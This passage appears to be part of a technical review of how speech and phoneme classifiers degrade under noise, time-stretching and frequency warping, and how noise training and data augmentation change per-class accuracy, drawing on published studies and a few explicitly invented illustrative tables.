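| /b/ | 76% | 80% |
| /d/ | 79% | 80% |

/t/ is the most fragile of the four when all are possible answers, but the most robust of the remaining three when /p/ is removed. These are estimates, because they assume that listeners would divide their answers among the remaining choices in the same proportions as before, and because Miller and Nicely used the vowel of "father" instead of "ee". But the change is large enough that whether "T" is fragile depends on whether "P" is a possible answer.

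In *A robust discrimination method based on selectively trained neural networks*, Anglade (1995) tested a method for separating confusable words, such as letters, in several noises and at several SNRs, and found it robust. Results for each letter across noise levels are much harder to find, although spoken letters would suit such a test well because people say them to machines.

### Digits and command words

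Digits should be easier than letters because most pairs differ in more than one sound. "Five" and "nine" have the same vowel, but both of their consonants differ. If noise changed each consonant into the other word's consonant in 10% of cases, independently, both would change in only 1% of cases, while two words that differ in one consonant would be confused in 10%. Listeners' results also suggest that "five" may be misrecognized more often than "nine" in white noise, because "five" contains /f/ and /v/, while "nine" contains two nasals. This is a prediction, not a measured result for a digit classifier.

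In *Isolated-Word Confusion Metrics and the PGPfone Alphabet*, Juola tried to use confusions between single sounds to measure the distance between whole words. He noted that researchers had studied these confusions since Miller and Nicely but had done little to extend them to words. He used his distance to search for a radio alphabet of words that are hard to confuse. The same calculation could show which command words are likely to fail first, but only if it uses confusions measured in the kind of noise where the commands will be used.

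In Speech Commands, some words are easy to confuse with others even without added noise. *Improving Pretrained YAMNet for Enhanced Speech Command Detection via Transfer Learning* (2025) gives the accuracy for each word in a 12-class test.

| Class | Accuracy without added noise |
|---|---|
| "on" | 89.1% |
| "go" | 89.2% |
| "no" | 92.2% |
| "yes" | 96.2% |
| "right" | 97.3% |

The network mostly mistook "go" for "no" and "on" for "off". If each word had about 400 test clips, the 8-point difference between "go" and "right" would be well above its margin of error of about 3 points, but the 3-point difference between "go" and "no" would be within its margin of 4.

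"Go" and "no" share a vowel, but /g/ and /n/ are not especially similar consonants. In Miller and Nicely's data at −12 dB, listeners mostly mistook /g/ for /d/ and /zh/. The network probably classified "go" as "no" because the word list lacked a closer match such as "dough".

These accuracies don't show which command fails first as noise increases, and per-word results at several noise levels are scarce. "Right" might be recognized accurately in quiet but fail at a lower noise level than "on". "Tree" could also seem more fragile than it is because "three" and "tree" have unequal numbers of training clips.

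The recordings for a better test already exist. *Filterbank Learning for Noise-Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2022) describes a noisy version of Speech Commands with eight kinds of noise at seven SNRs from −10 to 20 dB, and 497 test clips for each combination. If these were spread evenly over 12 classes, each class would have about 41 clips, and a recall of 60% would have a margin of error of 15 points, which is too wide to rank the words in any one noise. Combining the eight noises would reduce the margin to about 5 points if all the clips were independent, but would hide any class that fails early in only one noise.

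### Stretching and frequency warping

There is even less evidence on which classes fail first under stretching or warping. The 2011 study of listeners and a recogniser, *Effect of speech-intrinsic variations on human and automatic recognition of spoken phonemes*, offers indirect evidence because it included speech at different rates and pitches. These natural variations, together with vocal effort, dialect and accent, raised error rates by up to 120%, enough to turn an error rate of 10% into 22%. But people who speak faster also pronounce sounds less fully, so such errors can't be attributed to duration alone.

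Steinhardt and colleagues combined background noise and echoes with stretching, pitch shifts and the removal of some frequencies at each distortion level, so their confusion matrices can't isolate the effect of stretching. Jacques and colleagues changed only the tempo in their tests on isolated digits, but their main result concerned which network tolerated the change, not which digits were misclassified.

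Judging from the list of difficult letter pairs, compression should mainly affect pairs that differ in voicing, such as "P" and "B" or "T" and "D", because it shortens the voice onset time. A frequency warp should have more effect on pairs that differ in place of articulation, such as "B" and "D", because their bursts and formants lie at different frequencies. Sounds that depend on change over time, such as diphthongs and semivowels, may also be sensitive to stretching. Classification of these sounds improved a lot with the layers that Loweimi and colleagues added to track such change, but those layers may also have learned to handle different speeds.

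### How closely machine errors match listeners' errors

Some recent models misrecognise much the same sounds as listeners do, at least in clean speech. Elbanna and McDermott (2025), in *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reveals the Role of Context*, built PARROT, a network whose first stage simulates the inner ear. They gave the same synthesised non-words to PARROT and to listeners, who typed what they heard. The listeners got 31% of phonemes wrong, and two versions of PARROT got 33% and 35% wrong. Elbanna and McDermott's earlier account of the work, *Artificial Neural Networks Generate Human-like Continuous Speech Perception*, also reports correlations of 0.91 for consonants and 0.87 for vowels between the model's confusions and the listeners'.

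The next table shows how closely each system's accuracy on each sound correlates with listeners' accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that machine and listener accuracies rise and fall exactly together from sound to sound, even if the machine is less accurate overall.

| Comparison | Distortion | Correlation across sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Elbanna and McDermott, two versions of PARROT | None | 0.93 and 0.97 |
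| Cooke and Scharenborg, MFCCs | None | 0.81 |
| Cooke and Scharenborg, features modelled on hearing | None | 0.54 |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Quiet to strong mixed distortion | 0.2 to 0.45 |

The low values in the last row don't prove that noise removes the similarity, because Steinhardt and colleagues compared their network's errors on sentences with listeners' results from separate, earlier experiments. The other two studies gave people and machines the same recordings. Different talkers, noises and neighbouring sounds would lower the correlation even if the network made the same errors as people when given the same recordings.

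The high correlations may be slightly inflated. In the consonant challenge, both listeners and machines had most trouble with /th/ and /dh/, which the talkers had also often mispronounced. If some poor recordings remained in the test, listeners and machines would both tend to get them wrong. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 24 consonants. Their 95% intervals are about 0.60 to 0.91 for MFCCs and 0.17 to 0.77 for the other features.

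PARROT matched listeners best when it could use the sound before and after each phoneme, and less well without the layers that combine information over time. This suggests that a classifier given only a short segment may lose different classes from a listener who hears the whole syllable. Testing whether this holds in noise would require giving the classifier and listeners the same noisy recordings and comparing their SNR50 for each class.

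A machine can also match listeners' accuracy in noise while making different errors. In *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, Kim, Chernyak and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed second-language speakers at least as accurately as listeners did, but its transcripts differed substantially from the listeners', especially at low SNRs.

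## What does training on noisy or warped speech change?

Training on noisy speech makes a classifier more accurate in similar noise, but sometimes less accurate in quiet or on recordings from another source. Training on stretched or frequency-warped speech often raises average accuracy, but few experiments have measured whether it makes the classifier's decisions more stable under the same warps. Both kinds of training can lower accuracy on individual classes even when the average improves.

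### Matched and mismatched noise

Conditions are matched when the training and test recordings have the same type and level of noise, and mismatched otherwise. To measure how much a mismatch affects accuracy, an experimenter trains a separate copy of the classifier at each of several SNRs and tests every copy at all of them. The accuracies in this grid are invented.

| Trained | Tested in quiet | Tested at 10 dB | Tested at 0 dB |
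|---|---|---|---|
| In quiet | 96% | 70% | 30% |
| At 10 dB | 88% | 91% | 62% |
| At 0 dB | 60% | 80% | 78% |
| On a mixture of all three | 94% | 89% | 73% |

Each row is the stability curve of one trained classifier. In each column, the classifier trained on that column's condition is the most accurate, and the one trained on a mixture of conditions comes close.

Ager, Cvetković and Sollich (2013), in *Phoneme Classification in High-Dimensional Linear Feature Domains*, measured such a grid for six sounds from TIMIT (/b/, /f/, /m/, /r/, /t/ and /z/). They took a 64 ms segment from each of about 1,000 recordings per sound and added white noise at five levels from −18 to 6 dB. One set of classifiers used perceptual linear prediction (PLP) coefficients, which compress the spectrum much as MFCCs do, and the other used the 1,024 raw samples.

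| Classifier | Error at 6 dB | Error in quiet |
|---|---|---|
| PLP, trained at 6 dB | 2.8% | 53.7% |
| Waveform, adapted to 6 dB | 5.1% | 8.4% |

The PLP classifier trained only at 6 dB got more than half of the sounds wrong in quiet, where they should be easier to recognise. One likely reason is that noise raises the values of quiet frequency bands, so the classifier had no examples of how low those values are without noise.

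### Adapting a classifier by formula

The waveform classifier did not train on noise at all. Ager and colleagues trained it in quiet and then adjusted it to each noise level by calculation. It describes each sound by a few covariance matrices, which record how strongly the samples vary and how they vary together. Because added noise is independent of the speech, its variance adds to that of the speech, and each matrix Σ becomes

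Σ' = (Σ + σ²I) / (1 + σ²)

Here σ² is the noise power relative to the speech power (0.25 at 6 dB), and I is the identity matrix. The division brings the average power back to 1, the level to which Ager and colleagues scaled all recordings.

If one frequency component has a variance of 4 in one sound and 0.1 in another, the formula changes these values to 3.4 and 0.28 at 6 dB, and to 2.5 and 0.55 at 0 dB. At −18 dB they are 1.05 and 0.99, so the component hardly distinguishes the two sounds. The adapted classifier therefore gives less weight to differences that the noise has covered.

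No exact formula of this kind exists for MFCCs or PLP coefficients, because both are nonlinear functions of the waveform. The usual substitute is to rescale each feature to a standard mean and variance. When Ager and colleagues extended the test to all of TIMIT's sounds, the adapted waveform classifier did better than one using rescaled PLP features below about 18 dB. In quiet, its error rate was 32.1%, against 18.5% for the PLP classifier. Combining the two gave an error rate of 18.4% in quiet and kept much of the waveform classifier's advantage in noise.

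In pink noise, which has more power at low frequencies than white noise, PLP classifiers with matched training did better than the adapted waveform classifier at every noise level. But matched training requires a separate classifier for each noise condition, while the adaptation formula requires only an estimate of the noise.

### What a classifier learns from noise

Training on noisy speech can change which parts of the spectrum a classifier relies on. *A Subband-Based SVM Front-End for Robust ASR* (Yousafzai, Cvetković and colleagues, 2014) split TIMIT phone segments into 16 frequency bands and trained a separate classifier for each band, using only clean speech. A second stage then learned how much weight to give each band. This stage gave the low bands more weight when it was trained on a mixture of clean speech and speech in white noise at 0 dB than when it was trained on clean speech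 alone.

That makes sense for white noise, which masks the weak high frequencies of speech first. The mixture-trained version's error rate averaged 6.8 percentage points lower in white noise and 5.9 points lower in pink noise than that of an earlier classifier that used the whole waveform at once. The version whose second stage was trained only on noise-free speech got worse quickly as the noise increased.

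These weights might be wrong for other noises. In speech-shaped noise, listeners recognise /s/ and /t/ well because the high frequencies stay audible. A classifier that had learned from white noise to give those frequencies little weight could misclassify /s/ and /t/ at noise levels where they are still audible. Yousafzai and colleagues report only overall error rates, so their results don't test this prediction.

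### Noise training for spoken commands

The largest recent comparison covers whole words. Baranger and Maison trained 40 networks of different sizes, from 20,000 to 37 million weights, on Speech Commands. The networks belonged to five families:

- a simple feedforward network that averages over time
- the same kind of network with recurrent layers, which carry information from one frame to the next
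- a small convolutional network
- CNN14, a larger convolutional network
- a time-delay network, which applies convolutions along the time axis only

For noise training, they mixed every clip with vehicle and motor sounds, with explosions and gunshots, or with both, at random SNRs from −5 to 25 dB. All noisy tests used an SNR of 5 dB. The table gives the error rate of the best network in each setting. HuBERT is a large model that learned speech features from unlabelled recordings.

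| Test recordings | Mel features, clean training | Mel features, noise training | HuBERT features, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, no added noise | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| The same with noises used in training | 13.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| The same with new noises of the same kinds | 15.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| The same with MUSAN noises | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Digits from a Texas Instruments corpus | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
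| Digits, "yes" and "no" from Common Voice | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

Noise training cut errors by more than half in all three noisy tests and did not worsen the best result on Speech Commands without added noise. The severe failure in Ager and colleagues' experiment came from training at a single noise level, whereas a range that reaches 25 dB includes nearly clean clips.

On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the error rate almost doubled. Baranger and Maison attribute the increase to speakers who weren't in the training data. But the speakers in the Speech Commands test set were also new to the networks, so differences in accent, microphone or background may matter more. Using HuBERT features removed the increase, probably because HuBERT had already been trained on a much wider range of voices.

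Baranger and Maison summarise the results for all 40 networks with two measures. Fairness, F, is the average change in accuracy compared with clean training, added up over the original test set and a harder one:

F = average of [(x' − x) + (y' − y)]

Here x and y are a network's accuracies on the two sets after clean training, and x' and y' are the same accuracies after the new training. Despite its name, F does not measure whether the network treats speakers or classes equally. R is the robustness score described earlier, which rises as the gap between the two accuracies shrinks.

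R and F rank the training noises differently. Baranger and Maison conclude that combining vehicle noise with explosions and gunshots works better than using either alone. By R, this holds for the two tests with noises like those in training (4.38 against 3.05 for vehicle noise alone, and 2.95 against 2.44), but not for MUSAN (0.65 against 0.77). By F, vehicle noise alone is better than the combination in all five comparisons. On MUSAN, for example, it raised the two accuracies by a total of 5 points, compared with 1 point for the combination. Training on explosions and gunshots alone gave an F of −0.008 on MUSAN, so it did not help on average with music, speech and other everyday noise.

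### Whose stability does the curve show?

In Baranger and Maison's table, changing the training data lowered the best error rate in the first noisy test from 13.2% to 4.8%. If one laboratory trains on noise and another doesn't, the training data alone may explain a difference of this size between their stability curves. A noise-trained classifier's curve also tends to stay high over the SNRs it trained on, even if another design would do equally well with the same training.

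SNR50 can be especially misleading when a classifier does poorly in quiet. Ager and colleagues' PLP classifier was 97.2% accurate at 6 dB but only 46.3% accurate in quiet. Chance is 16.7% with six classes, so its SNR50 is the signal-to-noise ratio at which accuracy falls to 31.5%, halfway between chance and accuracy in quiet. Accuracy falls that far only in very strong noise, so the classifier gets an excellent SNR50.

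Comparing two designs fairly requires training both on the same noises at the same levels, then testing them on noises that neither was trained on. Training a second copy of each in quiet shows how much of its stability came from training on noise. Training noise also affects comparisons between classes of speech sounds. If it covers high frequencies, the order in which classes fail may reflect what the classifier learned to ignore.

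### Pretraining on noisy speech

Large speech models can be trained on noisy speech before they are trained for a particular task. HuBERT learns by predicting labels for hidden stretches of clean recordings. WavLM uses a similar method, but its training often adds noise or a second voice to the recording, and the model must still predict the labels of the original.

Poncelet, Wang and Van hamme (2024), in *Efficient Extraction of Noise-Robust Discrete Units from Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared self-supervised speech models by converting their features into discrete labels and feeding these to a recogniser trained only on clean speech. They also trained HuBERT further on noisy recordings, using the clean versions' labels as targets. The table gives word error rates for sentences.

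| Model | Clean | 15 or 20 dB | 5 or 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT base | 8.5% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| HuBERT base, further training on noise | 9.2% | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| WavLM base | 8.5% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| HuBERT large | 5.6% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| HuBERT large, further training on noise | 5.5% | 5.7% | 7.5% |

The two base models can be compared fairly directly because they are about the same size and were trained on the same 960 hours of speech. They did equally well without noise, but WavLM made about a quarter fewer errors in strong noise. Further training on noise helped HuBERT base even more. Its errors on clean speech rose from 8.5% to 9.2%, but Poncelet and colleagues put the standard deviation of each figure at 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the rise may be due to chance. Even without noise training, HuBERT large made far fewer errors in noise than HuBERT base, so size and the amount of clean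 data matter too.

In strong noise, 39.0% of WavLM's labels changed, compared with 38.4% for HuBERT base, so WavLM's lower word error rate did not come from more stable labels. Its label changes were apparently less harmful to word recognition, which is another reason not to judge a representation by its stability alone.

Results for children's speech show a similar pattern. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* uses recordings of French children aged 5 to 8 reading aloud, mostly in classrooms. The table gives phoneme error rates for a WavLM-based network and a smaller network without self-supervised pretraining.

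| Noise in the recording | WavLM | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Low (above 25 dB) | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Medium (10 to 25 dB) | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| High (below 10 dB) | 31.6% | 40.6% |

WavLM's advantage grows from 1.2 to 9.0 points, but noise in pretraining is only one possible cause. WavLM had about seven times as many weights as the other network and had learned from about 94,000 hours of speech, compared with 150 hours for the smaller network. Both then trained on the same 13 hours of children's recordings, which already contained classroom noise. Because the noise was part of the original recordings, the three groups contain different readings, and some may have been harder for reasons other than noise. On sentences alone, the smaller network did better in low noise.

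### Training on warped speech

Developers use three main methods to prepare recognisers for differences in speed and voice. Speed perturbation adds copies of the training recordings played at different speeds, usually 0.9 and 1.1 times the original. Vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP) rescales the frequency axis of each spectrogram by a random factor, as if the speaker had a longer or shorter vocal tract. Spectrogram masking, best known as SpecAugment, blanks out random blocks of time and frequency, so the network has to recognise the sound from what remains.

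*Investigation of Data Augmentation Techniques for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2022) notes that speed perturbation changes duration and the spectral envelope together, so a network trained on it gets longer sounds with lower formants and shorter sounds with higher ones. A pure time-stretch changes duration without moving the formants, so the network may tolerate it less well than a speed change of the same size. Masking doesn't change the timing or frequency of what remains, so there is no direct reason to expect it to improve stability under warps.

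Evidence that these methods improve accuracy is much easier to find than evidence about stability. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) notes that VTLP has consistently improved recognition of typical speech, and that time-stretching has helped with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speaking. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) adds VTLP, pitch shifts, stretches and noise to its training recordings for similar reasons. Better accuracy on natural recordings could come simply from more varied training examples.

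Measuring stability requires a grid like the one for noise, with training warps against test warps. Sarkar and colleagues reported one row of such a grid. Their keyword network trained on frequency warps from 0.80 to 1.20 and was still most accurate on unwarped speech. *Data Augmentation for Instrument Classification Robust to Audio Effects* (2019) made a more direct comparison, using musical instruments. A network trained without pitch shifts classified 69.8% of pitch-shifted sounds correctly, while one trained with them classified only 67.4% correctly. Pitch carries different information in music and speech, so the result may not transfer, but training on a distortion evidently doesn't guarantee tolerance to it.

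### Average gains and single-class losses

Studies of image recognition show that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of examples to the training data, can reduce accuracy on individual classes. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, examined networks trained on randomly cropped photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Strong cropping raises average accuracy, but earlier studies had found that it reduced accuracy on some classes by up to 20%.

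Kirichenko and colleagues trace many of these losses to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show little except a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network learns to label such pictures "car", and then gives the same label to pictures from the class "wheel". Cropping the wheels less wouldn't help, because the error comes from training on the cropped cars. Adjusting the augmentation of the classes that the network wrongly predicted more often raised accuracy on the affected group by 2.5%.

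Ambiguous labels made the harm look larger than it was. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any correct label for a photograph that showed several objects, the number of classes losing more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points.

Training on altered recordings can also make classifiers of other sounds worse at recognising some classes. Salamon and Bello (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Data Augmentation for Environmental Sound Classification*, raised average accuracy on ten city sounds from 73% to 79% by adding stretched, pitch-shifted, compressed and noisy copies to the training data. Every class gained from the full set, but adding background noise alone made the network worse at recognising air conditioners, whose steady hum is easy to mask. Even with the full set, the network confused air conditioners with idling engines more often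 than it did without the added copies. Pitch shifts were the only individual changes that harmed no class.

Training on noisy speech should make a classifier less likely to treat background hiss as evidence of a fricative, which would help correct the tendency to label everything /s/. But it could also make the classifier miss a faint /f/ in white noise, because the two may sound alike.

### Duration and formant cues

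In speech, a warp can make two classes overlap by changing the cue that separates them. As an invented example, suppose a language has short vowels that last 100 ms on average and long ones that last 150 ms, both with a standard deviation of 15 ms. A classifier that uses only duration does best with a boundary at 125 ms, which misclassifies about 5% of each class.

Now the developer adds copies of all vowels compressed to 0.8 and stretched to 1.25 times their length. The compressed long vowels average 120 ms and the stretched short ones 125 ms, so their durations overlap almost completely. Compression also packs durations closer together, so long vowels outnumber short ones just below 125 ms, and the best boundary moves down to about 117 ms. On unaltered vowels, the error rate rises to 14% for short vowels and falls to 1% for long ones. The remedy for the short-vowel errors is to compress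 the long vowels less.

A classifier that receives more of the sentence can avoid some of this harm because, as *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR* (2025) notes, speed perturbation leaves the relative durations of the sounds in an utterance unchanged. Listeners use relative duration too. According to *I Know You're Listening* (2025), which vowel people hear depends on the duration of both the vowel and the preceding context. Training on stretched copies is riskier for a classifier of isolated segments, which has no context for comparison.

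The importance of duration also depends on the language and the sound. According to *I Know You're Listening*, Japanese relies mainly on duration to distinguish vowels, Mandarin uses it as a secondary cue and French hardly uses it. In the paper's English tests, lengthening the vowel of "fool" helped listeners tell it from "full", but shortening the vowel of "full" helped little. The same time-stretch could therefore matter for one vowel of a pair and not for the other.

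VTLP could create a similar overlap between /s/ and /sh/, because raising all frequencies moves the hiss of /sh/ towards that of /s/. The classifier would then have to rely more on other evidence, such as the formants of the neighbouring vowel. If a warp is so large that listeners would hear a different sound, training with the old label lowers the classifier's flip rate by teaching it to keep an answer it should change.

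*Error Rate is Not Enough* (2026) is the closest speech counterpart to the image results. It breaks down transcription errors by type of sound for languages with little training data. SpecAugment reduced vowel and consonant errors by 18% but raised tone errors by 4% and errors in palatalisation (raising the tongue towards the hard palate while making a consonant) by 7%. Neither increase was visible in the overall error rate, which improved.

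The evidence that SpecAugment worsens tone recognition is modest. In Kakabe, a West African language, the 4% rise in tone errors was not statistically significant. Adding a second method, Random Replacement, cut tone errors by 9% compared with SpecAugment alone, but the p-value of 0.043 would probably not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper suggests that the categories that suffered may be too rare in the training data, or signalled by too few cues, for the network to recognise them when masking removes a cue.

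Speed perturbation had almost no net effect in the same experiments, but it changed the mix of errors. The recogniser inserted 11% fewer extra vowels and 6% fewer extra consonants, but missed or replaced more sounds. A test with fixed segments, where insertions and omissions cannot occur, would show only the increase in replacements and might make speed perturbation look harmful.
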